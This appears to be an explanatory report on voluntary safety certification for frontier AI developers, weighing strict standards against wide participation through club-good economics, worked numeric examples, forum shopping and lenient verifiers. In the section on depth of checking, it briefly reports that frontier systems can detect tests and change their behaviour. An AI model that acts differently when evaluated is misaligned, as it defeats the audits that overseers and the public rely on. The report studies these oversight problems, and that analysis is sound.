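# Strict Standards or Wide Participation in Voluntary AI Safety Certification

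## Voluntary certification of AI developers and the designer's choice

Certification is a process in which an independent body attests that an organization, or one of its products or systems, meets specified requirements, usually by issuing a mark or label. This definition comes from the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by an international working group of academics, companies and nonprofits. Voluntary AI safety certification is for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and each developer can decline to take part. Its main aim is to lower catastrophic risk, the chance of mass-casualty or irreversible harm from people misusing a model or losing control of it.

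Because certification is voluntary, a strict standard gives companies a reason to stay out, while a lax one attracts members but changes little in what they do. Coglianese and Nash (2008), in *Government Clubs*, compared voluntary programs that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran for polluting businesses, and concluded that such a program could have "high growth or high standards" but not both. Part of their explanation is political, since agencies felt they had to attach heavier demands to bigger rewards, and AI schemes may not face the same pressure.

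The choice became a practical one in 2026. AI agents attacked business and government websites while developers were testing the agents' hacking ability, and the heads of leading AI companies then committed to outside evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). California's governor has asked experts to recommend by November whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems.

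### What a scheme consists of

A scheme here means a voluntary arrangement in which developers accept a safety standard in return for some benefit. It needs a standard, a verifier (the outside body that checks the developer), a certificate, a benefit and some penalty for failure. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a scheme for AI that has all of these. A private body with a government license publishes technical requirements for safety and security. Developers opt in to certification, and the body audits them once a year. In return, victims cannot sue a certified developer in tort (the branch of law that compensates people for injury) when someone else misuses its model to cause harm. The private body can withdraw this protection from a developer that breaks the rules, and the protection does not apply if the developer was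 reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government audits the private bodies and can revoke their licenses.

Other schemes, such as forest certification, have the same structure. A firm meets a benchmark of good practice, pays a fee and labels its wood. The firm benefits because customers who trust the label will pay more. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) treats such programs as clubs in which only members gain the reputation, but everyone benefits from the cleaner environment.

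The label has value because customers cannot judge a company's safety practices themselves. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to AI. Buyers who cannot tell a careful company from one that only claims to be careful discount both companies' claims equally, so the careful company cannot recover what it spends on safety teams and testing. Publishing more information is a poor remedy, since a company that documents its models' weaknesses gives plaintiffs and competitors material to use against it, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids that risk. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners cited in the paper, 73 percent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices would probably do better financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess risk as good. The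 survey is small and the paper argues for certification, but the mechanism is familiar in economics.

A label probably works less well for catastrophic risk. Van 't Veld and Kotchen separate a green product's private benefit to its buyer, such as better health or a warm glow, from the public benefit that reaches buyers and non-buyers alike. A bank that chooses a safer AI model gains very little, as a customer, from a slightly lower chance of an engineered pandemic. Customers may therefore not pay much more for a label alone, which is a reason to consider benefits that only a government can grant, such as Ball's protection from lawsuits.

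Governments, industry associations and nonprofits all run voluntary schemes. Van 't Veld and Kotchen's environmental examples include Energy Star, a label for energy-efficient products run by US government agencies; the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, run by a forestry trade association; and the Audubon Society's certification of golf courses. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines the Frontier Model Forum and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, and draws lessons for both from industry safety bodies in aviation and nuclear power.

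Who runs a scheme affects how strict it will be. In van 't Veld and Kotchen's analysis, an industry association looks after its members' gains, an environmental group cares about the public benefit, and a government weighs everyone's welfare. A government also has fewer tools, because it must treat firms equally and so cannot turn away a qualified applicant or order a reluctant firm to join. Often it can only set a standard and let firms decide whether to join, so the standard determines both what members must do and how many there are.

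### Regulatory markets

Much of the current thinking about AI certification comes from an idea in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), first published as a preprint in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, a frontier developer that such a system would regulate. They argue that legislators and agencies lack the technical skill to turn a goal like "safe" into tests that an AI system can pass or fail. Industry standards bodies have more of this skill but no democratic mandate, even though many of the choices are about values. They think the international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, shows both problems because it lets each business set its own objectives for responsible AI and work out the technical detail itself.

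Under their proposal, a government sets the outcomes it wants, either as a number (such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars) or as a principle. Private regulators then apply for licenses by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes. One regulator might collect data from the cars it oversees and use machine learning to spot driving that makes accidents more likely. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because the license fixes the level of safety they must deliver.

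The approach works better for car accidents than for catastrophes. A government can count crashes and compare private regulators' records. It cannot do this for a catastrophe that has never happened and would be unacceptable even once, so it would have to judge the regulators by proxies such as test results, and a regulator could do well on those while missing the danger.

Hadfield and Clark's version is also compulsory, so a company decides which regulator to hire, while Ball's lets it decide whether to have one at all. Only an opt-in scheme faces what economists call a participation constraint, meaning that joining must be worth at least as much to a developer as staying out. Lawmakers have pursued both approaches. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a US House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require the largest developers to retain a licensed independent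 verification organization (IVO), the usual name for a private verifier that a government has approved. Connecticut has chosen a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without shielding it entirely. California's SB 813 is also voluntary, since the state's new laws do not make an audit a condition of doing business, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

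In most of these designs the developer picks and pays its own verifier, which gives the verifier a financial reason to be lenient. The AI Frontiers essay therefore proposes replacing this arrangement with compulsory liability insurance. A lenient verifier makes even a strict standard lax in practice.

### Stringency and participation

Stringency is how much a scheme demands. A designer can set its three parts separately: the level of the requirements, the depth of checking and the penalty for failure.

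The level of a standard is what it requires. One scheme might require a developer only to publish a safety policy. Another might require the developer to show, before release, that its model gives no serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

Depth of checking is how closely the verifier examines the developer. The verifier might read the developer's summary of its tests, or it might have the deep, secure access to non-public information that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for. Depth matters more in AI than in most industries. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that frontier systems can increasingly detect a test and adjust their behavior to it, so a verifier that sees only test scores may learn only how the system behaves during tests.

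The penalty is what a developer loses if it fails. Under Ball's scheme, it could lose its protection from lawsuits, which would be serious for a company with many users. The White House accord of September 2026, by contrast, promises outside audits but has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

The EPA's 33/50 program was lax in all three of these ways. It began in 1991 with the goal of cutting national releases of seventeen toxic chemicals, first by 33 percent and then by 50. According to Coglianese and Nash, a company joined by having a manager write the agency a short letter promising to reduce releases of at least one of the chemicals, by any amount. The agency supplied a one-paragraph sample letter. Every company received the same certificate of appreciation whatever it had promised, and the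 EPA did not try to find out whether individual companies kept their promises.

The simpler way to measure participation is to count the developers that join, but it is more useful to add up their risk shares. A developer's risk share is the fraction of total catastrophic risk that comes from it. The two measures can differ greatly. About 10,000 companies were eligible for the EPA's 33/50 program, and the 600 that the agency invited first, or 6 percent, accounted for about 66 percent of releases of the targeted chemicals.

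Frontier AI has far fewer companies, but the same gap between participation and risk covered can occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies train frontier models and three of them account for 80 percent of the risk. A scheme that signs up the other seven covers 70 percent of the developers but only 20 percent of the risk. Nobody can measure AI risk shares the way the EPA could tabulate chemical releases, so any estimate has to rely on rough proxies, such as how capable a company's models are and how well it guards them. Even a rough estimate of the risk covered is a better guide than a list of participating companies.

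### Protection as a product

A scheme protects the public to the extent that it covers risk and reduces the risk it covers. In its simplest form:

protection = share of risk covered × added safety per member

Added safety is the reduction in risk beyond what developers would have achieved without joining. When members differ, it is calculated by multiplying each member's risk share by the fraction of its risk that membership removes, then adding the results. Van 't Veld and Kotchen's model has the same structure, with *n* identical firms that each meet a standard *θ* and together produce a public good *Θ* = *nθ*.

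The protection a voluntary certification provides is the share of developers it covers multiplied by the safety it adds per member, so it is zero if either factor is zero. If every frontier developer in the world signed a pledge to "take safety seriously" and none of them changed anything, coverage would be 100 percent but there would be no added protection. A standard thorough enough to remove all catastrophic risk from any company meeting it would also provide no protection if no company joined.

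Any scheme that attracts some developers and reduces their risk does better than one that nobody joins or one that changes nothing, but the formula does not determine how strict the best scheme is. A lax scheme that covers 90 percent of the risk and cuts each member's risk by 5 percent removes 4.5 percent of the total. A demanding scheme that covers only 30 percent but cuts its members' risk by half removes 15 percent. If the demanding scheme covered only 5 percent, it would remove 2.5 percent, and the lax one would be better. The best level of strictness depends on how fast developers leave as the demands rise, and on which ones leave first.

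The formula adds up risk shares, which is reasonable only while each developer's own chance of causing a catastrophe is small. It also assumes that the scheme doesn't affect developers outside it, although a strict scheme could push customers or staff toward them.

Added safety is the easier of the two factors to overstate. A developer that would have met the standard anyway adds no safety by joining, however large its share of the risk. Van 't Veld and Kotchen avoid this issue by assuming that without a club, firms would do nothing green because they could not charge for it, so the whole standard counts as a gain. The 33/50 record shows how wrong that assumption can be. By the end of 1995, releases of the seventeen chemicals had fallen by 55 percent from their 1988 level, exceeding the goal. But 28 percent of the reduction that the EPA credited to the program took place between 1988 and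 1990, before the program existed. About a fifth of the total fall in releases through 1996 came from one solvent that was already subject to a ban under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

Frontier developers also have reasons to be careful without certification, since they have reputations to protect and can face lawsuits. A 2025 California law, summarized in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, already requires some of them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A new scheme that certified them for publishing a framework would add almost no safety. If it offered protection from lawsuits as the benefit of joining, it would remove one of their existing reasons for care, and could reduce safety unless its standard made up for the loss.

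On the other side, "what the developer would have done anyway" includes what it would have done in later years. Papakonstantinou and colleagues list companies that have cut back their internal safety and ethics work: Meta disbanded its responsible-AI team, Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganized its safety functions under commercial pressure. A developer that meets the standard today might not meet it in two years. If membership discourages such cutbacks, the scheme makes the developer safer later than it would otherwise have been, even though nothing changes on the day it joins. This works only if the verifier keeps checking and the developer has something to lose by leaving.

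## How strictness changes the number of members: an economic model

Van 't Veld and Kotchen built their green-clubs model of environmental labels, published in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management* in 2011, to work out how quickly firms leave as a scheme demands more of them. The model includes a standard, the cost of meeting it and the price buyers pay for the label, so with some changes it can also describe certification for AI developers.

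### Voluntary programs as clubs

In economics, a club is a group that shares something it can withhold from outsiders and that one member can use without leaving less for the others. Members of a golf club, for example, share a course that isn't crowded. James Buchanan published the theory in 1965, and the political scientist Aseem Prakash applied it to voluntary environmental programs in 2000. Members of such a program share its good reputation.

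Golfers pay fees, while the main burden on members of a voluntary program is meeting its requirements. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied ISO 14001, an international standard for how companies manage their effects on the environment. Setting up the management system and having an outside auditor check it cost a facility between $25,000 and more than $100,000. They compared about 3,700 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that joining reduced the time a facility spent in violation of government regulations. Because facilities choose whether to join, the finding depends on statistical controls for the differences between members and nonmembers.

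New members make a program's name better known and share the cost of promoting it, but a label that every company has cannot help anyone pick out the careful ones. A stricter standard also makes the name more valuable, but the program then costs more to join and may have fewer members. In a 2013 review, *Green Clubs: Collective Action and Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Potoski and Prakash measured a program's total effect as its membership times the improvement per member. They called for research on the "elasticity of recruitment", the percentage by which membership changes when the standard becomes 1 percent stricter.

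### When firms join

Van 't Veld and Kotchen's model has many identical firms, each making one unit of a product, and equally many identical buyers. Buyers cannot see how a firm makes its product, but they trust the club's certificate. Four quantities determine whether a firm joins:

- *θ* is the standard. A firm that makes the conventional product has *θ* = 0.
- *f*(*θ*) is the most that a buyer will pay on top of the normal price for a product that meets the standard. It rises with *θ*, but each further step adds less than the one before.
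- *αθ* is the extra cost of making a product that meets the standard. Every step costs the same amount, *α*.
- *c*(*n*) is each member's share of the cost of running the club when it has *n* members.

A firm gains by joining as long as the price premium covers both of its costs, and the premium cannot exceed *f*(*θ*). If anyone who meets the standard can join, firms keep doing so until the gain is gone:

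*f*(*θ*) − *αθ* − *c*(*n*) = 0

This is the participation constraint for the last firm to join. The gain disappears because the cost per member, *c*(*n*), eventually rises. At first it falls as firms join, since they split the fixed costs of writing the standard and promoting the label. Later, the club has to check many different production methods and hire more of a limited supply of certifiers, which raises the cost. AI certification would probably reach this stage early, because few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models.

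The equation shows why membership rises and then falls with strictness. A firm has *f*(*θ*) − *αθ* left after paying for compliance, and the more it has left, the higher the running costs it can bear and the larger the club can grow. Buyers pay nothing for an empty certificate (*θ* = 0), but the club would still have running costs, so nobody joins. As the standard rises from zero, the price buyers will pay at first grows faster than the cost of compliance, and more firms join. But each step adds less to the price than the one before and the same amount to the cost, so the amount left over peaks and then shrinks. Membership is highest at the peak, where one more step adds as much to the price as to the cost.

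A lax standard and a strict one can therefore attract the same number of firms. A sponsor that looked only at its membership list could not tell whether the standard was too low or too high.

### The most protective standard

Suppose a sponsor wants as much protection as possible, meaning the largest value of *nθ*. Tightening the standard makes every remaining member safer but drives some members out, and the best point is where the two effects cancel. Writing *n*′ for the change in membership per step of strictness, this happens when

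*n* + *θn*′ = 0, or equally −*θn*′/*n* = 1

The left side of the second equation is the elasticity of recruitment with its sign reversed. The equation means that the sponsor should tighten the standard until making it 1 percent stricter would lose 1 percent of the members. If that would lose only half a percent, the standard is too lax, and if it would lose 2 percent, the standard is too strict.

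The most protective standard is therefore stricter than the one that attracts the most members. If the sponsor makes the latter slightly stricter, it gains safety and loses almost no members.

An example with invented numbers, not taken from van 't Veld and Kotchen, makes the difference clearer. Let *f*(*θ*) = 4√*θ*, *α* = 1 and *c*(*n*) = 1 + ((*n* − 10)/10)². The running cost per member is lowest, at 1, when the club has ten members.

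| Standard *θ* | Buyers pay *f*(*θ*) | Left after compliance | Members *n* | Protection *nθ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 27 | 109 |
| 8 | 11.31 | 3.31 | 25 | 202 |
| 11 | 13.27 | 2.27 | 21 | 234 |
| 13 | 14.42 | 1.42 | 16 | 214 |
| 13.9 | 14.91 | 1.01 | 11 | 155 |
| 14 | 14.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |

(The protection column uses unrounded membership numbers.)

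Membership peaks at *θ* = 4 with 27 firms. Protection peaks near *θ* = 11, where the club has about a fifth fewer firms but provides more than twice as much protection. At *θ* = 8, making the standard 1 percent stricter loses only 0.3 percent of members, so protection still increases. At *θ* = 13 it loses 2.7 percent, and the sponsor would do better to relax the standard.

Above a standard of about 13.9, the club disappears. Running a club costs at least 1 per member, whatever its size, and above this standard firms have less than 1 left after compliance. The last ten firms leave together, and protection drops from about 139 to zero.

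Setting the standard too high can therefore lose much more protection than setting it too low. A sponsor that aims for 11 loses 14 percent of the possible protection if it sets the standard three steps too low, at 8, and all of it if it sets the standard three steps too high, at 14.

This matters most when the sponsor doesn't know what firms will accept. Suppose buyers are equally likely to pay 10 percent less than 4√*θ* or 10 percent more. If they pay less, no club survives above a standard of about 10.9. A standard of 11, which is nearly ideal on the sponsor's best guess, gives no protection if buyers pay less and 287 if they pay more, for an average of 144. A standard of 10 gives 162 and 271, for an average of 216. The sponsor should therefore set the standard a little below its best guess of the ideal.

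Protection drops this sharply because all the firms are identical and reach their limit at the same level of strictness. If some could meet the standard more cheaply than others, firms would leave at different points and protection would fall more gradually. The case for caution would be weaker, but it would still hold wherever protection falls faster above the ideal standard than below it.

### What different sponsors choose

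Van 't Veld and Kotchen compare the standards that three kinds of sponsor would choose with the one that would be best for society. They measure social welfare as

*W* = *n*[*f*(*θ*) − *αθ* − *c*(*n*)] + *B* × *g*(*nθ*)

The first part is the private gain to the club's members and their customers, and the second is the public benefit. Here *g* rises with total protection, and *B* is larger when more people benefit or when each of them values the benefit more.

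An environmental campaign group cares only about *nθ*, so it follows the 1 percent rule. A government cares about both the private gain and the public benefit, but it has to admit every firm that qualifies, so firms keep joining until the private gain is zero. Only the public benefit is left, so the government chooses the same standard as the campaign group. The value of *B* doesn't affect this choice, because *B* multiplies the public benefit without changing which standard makes it largest. A club against litter and a club against pandemics would therefore have equally strict standards if buyers paid the same for the two labels and compliance cost the same.

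That standard is best for society at only one value of the public benefit, *B*. When *B* is larger, the club is too lax and too small. Tightening the standard would not help, because too many firms would leave. The government could reach the best outcome by paying firms to join, which would allow both a stricter standard and more members. When *B* is smaller, the club is too strict and too large, and the government should charge an entry fee. Catastrophic AI risk probably belongs in the first group, since nearly everyone would benefit from lowering it.

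An industry association wants the highest profit per member. If antitrust law forces it to admit every qualified firm, firms join until no profit is left, so the association has no reason to start a club. If it can limit membership, it picks the standard that leaves firms the most profit after compliance costs and the number of members that makes the club cheapest to run per member. In the example, this gives a standard of 4 and ten members, each making a profit of 3. Total protection is 40, compared with 234 for the campaign group.

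A government might still prefer the industry's club when the public benefit is small, because the members' profits also count toward welfare. It might waive antitrust rules so that the industry could form one. This argument does not apply to catastrophic risk, because a small, profitable club would leave most of the danger in place. All of these results assume that the club catches every member that cheats, and the comparison changes when checking is imperfect.

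Real labels fit part of this pattern. Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2017), in *The institutional design of ecolabels*, surveyed the managers of 189 environmental labels about their labels' rules. Only 49 percent of industry labels required third-party audits, compared with 64 percent of independent labels and 68 percent of government labels. Industry labels were also the least likely to assess their own environmental impact, at 46 percent compared with 70 and 71 percent for the other two groups. Government and independent labels differed little on these two measures, as in van 't Veld and Kotchen's model, but independent labels were somewhat more likely to require outside certification and corrective action after a failure.

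The survey recorded whether a label had a certain kind of rule, but not how demanding the rule was. An industry label could require an audit against a very low standard and still count as having an audit rule. Managers reported on their own labels, and industry sponsors were less likely to take part, perhaps because those with weak rules didn't want to describe them. Darnall and colleagues also explain the weakness of industry labels differently from the green-clubs model. They say buyers cannot tell a weak label from a strong one, while in the model buyers know exactly how strict the standard is and the industry still chooses a lower one.

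### Why buyers do not pay for the public benefit

The equation that determines who joins omits the public benefit, because one buyer's choice has almost no effect on the total amount of protection. Each buyer therefore pays only for the private benefit. If scientists discovered that the harm was ten times worse than they had thought, the public benefit would be ten times larger, but the club would gain no members unless buyers also became willing to pay more for the private benefit.

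Shopping habits seem to support this. Potoski and Prakash's review cites a 2009 survey in which 60 percent of consumers said they had bought a product because of its environmental qualities, yet most kinds of green product had not reached a mass market. Organic food had done better, which the review attributes to buyers' belief that it is good for their own health. Energy Star appliances have a similar advantage because they lower the owner's electricity bill.

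The reasoning assumes that each buyer is small. A national government that buys AI services for its whole administration is a large customer, and it answers to the people a catastrophe would harm. It could reasonably pay more for services from a developer that meets a strict standard, even if its own offices would notice no difference.

### How well the model fits frontier AI

Business customers do have some reason to pay for safer AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI company that supplies several competing businesses. Travel agencies, for example, might use its model in a chatbot, and their reputations would suffer if the chatbot gave customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. The AI company can prevent some of these accidents with more safety training, and the agencies will then pay more for access. Each extra batch of training data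 prevents fewer accidents than the last, so the amount the agencies will pay levels off, just as *f*(*θ*) does. The AI company may still invest too little for the good of the industry, because it doesn't receive the full value of the safety it adds.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks. If a standard covers only those, *f*(*θ*) could be close to zero at every level of strictness, and no club could then survive on customers' money alone.

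Van 't Veld and Kotchen treat the number of members as a quantity that can shrink smoothly, but there are few frontier developers, and a scheme with five members can only go from five to four. If the five pose equal risks, losing one removes a fifth of the coverage, and the stricter standard has to reduce risk by 25 percent more at each remaining member to make up for the loss. Between one departure and the next, the standard can be tightened without losing any members. The most protective standard would therefore sit just below the point at which some developer would leave, which is dangerous to aim for without knowing exactly where that point is. Frontier developers also account for very different shares of the risk, so it matters which one leaves.

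A club is harder to start when there are few candidates. In the numerical example, the benefits of membership cover its costs only if at least four firms join at a standard of 13, and at least nine at a standard of 13.9. If fewer join, they lose money and leave. A strict scheme could therefore fail at the start even though it would have been stable once enough developers had joined.

The model also leaves out competition between firms. In van 't Veld and Kotchen's setup, meeting the standard costs a firm the same whether or not its rivals meet it. Frontier developers, however, compete on speed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes how a lab that is alone in letting outsiders try to refute its safety claims falls behind in funding, hiring and market position, because the checking takes time and resources. The lab would lose much less ground if its competitors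 accepted the same checks. The same standard could then have two stable outcomes, one in which every lab joins and one in which none does, so a scheme might have no members even if its standard is not too strict.

Competitors also share a reputation, so a serious accident at one AI company could turn the public against the whole industry, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did for American nuclear power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes this as a free-rider problem, since each company gains when the others are careful and would rather leave the cost to them. The US nuclear industry responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which operators police each other. The paper suggests the Frontier Model Forum could be the beginning of something similar for AI, though it still has a very long way to go.

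A better reputation for the whole industry gives any one company little reason to join, because outsiders benefit as much as members. Some trade associations therefore require their members to take part, as the American Chemistry Council did with Responsible Care, its safety and environmental program. A company can still leave the association, so the requirement works only if the association offers other benefits the company wants.

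Finally, *θ* is a single number, but an AI standard covers many things, and customers value some of them more than others. A bank may pay for good data security but not for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A sponsor could require both for one certificate, so that a developer that wants the security label would also have to run the weapons tests, and what customers pay for security would cover the cost of the tests. This works only up to a point, because every requirement that customers don't pay for leaves the developer with less after compliance and brings the scheme closer to the level at which developers leave.

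## How strict a certifier must be to be believed

The green-clubs model assumes buyers know exactly how strict a label is. In practice, a customer, insurer or court often sees only that a developer passed, and has to judge what the pass is worth. If the certifier passes too many developers that should have failed, nobody will act on its certificate and developers will have little reason to join.

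### What a pass is worth as evidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of developers have adequate safeguards, and that customers will use a developer's models only if they are at least 70 percent confident in its safeguards. Without certification, customers would avoid every developer. A certifier passes every adequate developer, but also some inadequate ones, because its pass mark is low or its tests miss flaws.

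Out of 100 applicants, 40 deserve a certificate. For a customer to be 70 percent confident that a certified developer is adequate, those 40 must make up at least 70 percent of the passes, so the certifier can issue at most 57 certificates, 17 of them to inadequate developers. It can therefore pass up to 29 percent of the 60 inadequate applicants and customers will still rely on its certificates, although 30 percent of them are undeserved. If customers need to be 90 percent confident, it can pass only 7 percent of the inadequate applicants.

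For any share *p* of adequate applicants and any required confidence *t*, the limit is

largest share of inadequate applicants that can pass = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *t*)/*t*

The certifier can be more lenient when most applicants are adequate, and must be stricter when the people relying on it need more confidence. The formula assumes that no adequate developer fails. If one in five failed, the limit at 70 percent confidence would fall from 29 to 23 percent, because a pass is informative only to the extent that adequate developers are more likely than inadequate ones to get one.

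Outsiders differ in how sure they need to be. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, told Fortune (2026) that big companies buying AI models may demand audits to be confident that the models work as promised and have no hidden risks. A civil court usually asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not, so a judge with no other evidence could rely on a certifier that passes almost two-thirds of inadequate developers. Such a certifier would be far too lenient for the customers in the example.

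An insurer can adjust its premium to its confidence that a developer is adequate, so it doesn't need a threshold. If only inadequate developers caused losses, a certificate that raised that confidence from 40 to 70 percent would halve the expected claims, and one that raised it from 40 to 90 percent would cut them to a sixth. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes how premiums tied to safety standards and certification would give developers a financial reason to meet them.

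### Forum shopping

Applicants who can choose their certifier have a reason to look for a lenient one. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) analyzed this choice for companies that want a standards body to endorse their technology and for others who need an endorsement, such as companies issuing securities.

In their model, the applicant picks a certifier. Certifiers differ in how much they care about the applicant's interests compared with the quality users get. The certifier studies the product, decides whether to endorse it and may demand changes to the product or its price. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more users or makes them willing to pay more. The applicant chooses the friendliest certifier that users will still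 believe.

In the example above, that certifier passes 29 percent of inadequate developers. A stricter one would bring a developer no extra customers and would lower its chance of passing, since a developer can't be certain that its safeguards are adequate.

Lerner and Tirole also find that applicants with more attractive products choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. Suppose customers already think a well-known developer is 60 percent likely to have adequate safeguards. It can go to a certifier that passes 64 percent of inadequate developers, and its own chance of passing rises from 57 to 86 percent.

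The most trusted developers would then get the lightest examination and change the least to earn their certificates. They may also be the largest developers and account for the largest shares of the risk. Customers would gain little too. Someone who needs 70 percent confidence to use a developer is indifferent about using it at exactly 70 percent, so a certificate that only just reaches that level is worth nothing to them on average.

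Technology standards provide some evidence for the pattern. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) found that bodies friendlier to a technology's sponsors required fewer concessions from them, and that higher-quality standards tended to go to the friendlier bodies. These are correlations, and the one with concessions was weaker where sponsors had few bodies to choose from. AI developers may be in that position, since Connecticut's pilot allows at most five verifiers.

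### When a firm prefers the toughest test

Some firms seek out tough reviewers. *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2011) models a firm that knows whether its new product is good or bad but can't prove it to buyers. The firm chooses how tough a public test to take and sets its price after the result. All the tests are equally expert, meaning the gap between the pass rates of good and bad products is the same for every test. A tougher test fails more of both kinds of product.

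The table applies their model to invented numbers, with a gap of 50 percentage points and buyers who have no information of their own beyond their starting opinion. A product that everyone knows is good sells for 1. The last two columns give the average price of a good product.

| Test | Good products that pass | Bad products that pass | Price if buyers start 40% confident | Price if buyers start 60% confident |
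|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Softest | 100% | 50% | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Middling | 75% | 25% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Toughest | 50% | 0% | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The firm always prefers either the toughest or the softest test to one in between. When buyers are skeptical, it chooses the toughest, because passing convinces them completely and a firm that fails can still sell at a lower price. When buyers already like the product or have good information about it, they have less to learn from a tough test, so the firm chooses the softest. Gill and Sgroi illustrate this with Microsoft, which gave an early preview of Windows 7 to a blogger known for liking the company. For the PC version of the game *Halo*, which buyers knew less about, Microsoft invited a review site that had called the original overrated.

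Gill and Sgroi get a different result from Lerner and Tirole because their firm can raise its price after passing a tough test and lower it after failing a soft one. Whether AI developers shop for soft verifiers may therefore depend on what they get for passing. If every licensed verifier's certificate brings the same legal protection, developers will probably choose the softest verifier. If insurers charge developers less for holding a tougher certificate, a new company that few people trust might choose the toughest verifier, while an established one might still prefer an easy pass.

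Testing is also free in the Gill and Sgroi model, and a firm that refuses a test reveals that its product is bad. A frontier developer could refuse because of the cost or to protect its secrets, so customers would learn less from a refusal.

### Why a certifier may not want to be accurate

A certifier has reason to be lenient even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. In Bouvard and Levy (2013), *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, good and bad sellers both pay the certifier a fixed fee up front. Good sellers want an accurate certifier because its certificate fetches a higher price. Bad sellers want to pass for good ones, so they look for a certifier that good sellers use but that might not catch them.

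Suppose that 40 out of 100 sellers have good products, and that getting certified costs a quarter of what a product known to be good is worth. Some good sellers would rather keep their product than sell it at the going price, so not all of them apply. With the value that good sellers put on keeping their products spread evenly, Bouvard and Levy's equations give the following numbers of applicants:

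- A certifier that catches 40 percent of bad products gets 22 applicants, 16 of them with bad products.
- One that catches two-thirds gets 40, half of them with bad products.
- One that catches 75 percent or more gets 30, all with good products, because bad sellers no longer find it worth applying.

The certifier earns most when its reputation for accuracy is intermediate. If its reputation is higher, it has a reason to become less accurate so that bad sellers will come back. Concern for its reputation, which people often expect to keep a certifier honest, then makes it more lenient. This holds only if demand from bad sellers falls fast enough as accuracy rises. Otherwise the certifier's profit could keep rising with its accuracy.

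Bouvard and Levy have credit-rating agencies in mind. They quote a former senior vice-president of Moody's, who said the agency had replaced a culture of getting ratings right with a "business-friendly" one.

They then add a second certifier. If each seller can hold only one certificate, good sellers go to the more accurate certifier and bad sellers follow them, since a certificate that good sellers don't use is worthless. Competition then weakens the incentive to become less accurate. If sellers can hold several certificates, and a second one is cheap enough, every seller who applies goes to both certifiers. The certifiers no longer compete for clients, and each becomes more lenient to offset the other's checking.

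An AI scheme could aim for the better case by allowing each developer only one current certificate. It would also need to publish every application, including failures. In the first example, an inadequate developer has a 29 percent chance of passing. If it could secretly try three verifiers whose mistakes were unrelated, its chance of at least one pass would be 64 percent, and customers could be only 51 percent confident in a certificate. Verifiers that used the same tests would tend to make the same mistakes, so repeated attempts would do less damage.

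### Verifiers that developers choose and pay

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in the AI Frontiers essay that government-approved verifiers (IVOs) would repeat the failure of the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies issuing securities could shop for an agency that would approve them, which put pressure on the agencies to be lenient. An IVO that depends on repeat business from developers would have the same incentive. Weil thinks a liability shield makes this worse because it gives developers a reason to do only what earns the shield.

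Supporters of IVOs reply that the state licenses them. Fathom, the nonprofit that drafted model legislation for IVOs, presents this in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* as a way to combine public accountability with private expertise. In the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose, a private regulator that skimps on safety to win clients can lose its license, and its competitors have a reason to expose it. Hadfield and Clark also expect oversight to be easier, since a government might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. They blame the credit-rating failure on weak oversight, because the agencies were legally shielded from liability for their errors and had no formal government supervision.

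Weil answers that a government able to second-guess the verifiers' technical judgments would have much less need for them. This is only partly right, since checking a verifier can be easier than doing its job. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could test private regulators of drones by trying to break into the drones' algorithms itself. For AI, it could give each verifier a model with a planted weakness and see which verifiers find it. The government would need some in-house experts for this, as Hadfield and Clark accept, but probably fewer than it would need to examine every developer.

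Hadfield and Clark's own concessions are more damaging for frontier AI. They say two or three developers of one kind of AI would be too few to sustain a competitive market of regulators. A verifier with so few clients might not survive losing one, and the state would hesitate to revoke a license if only one or two other verifiers could take over the work.

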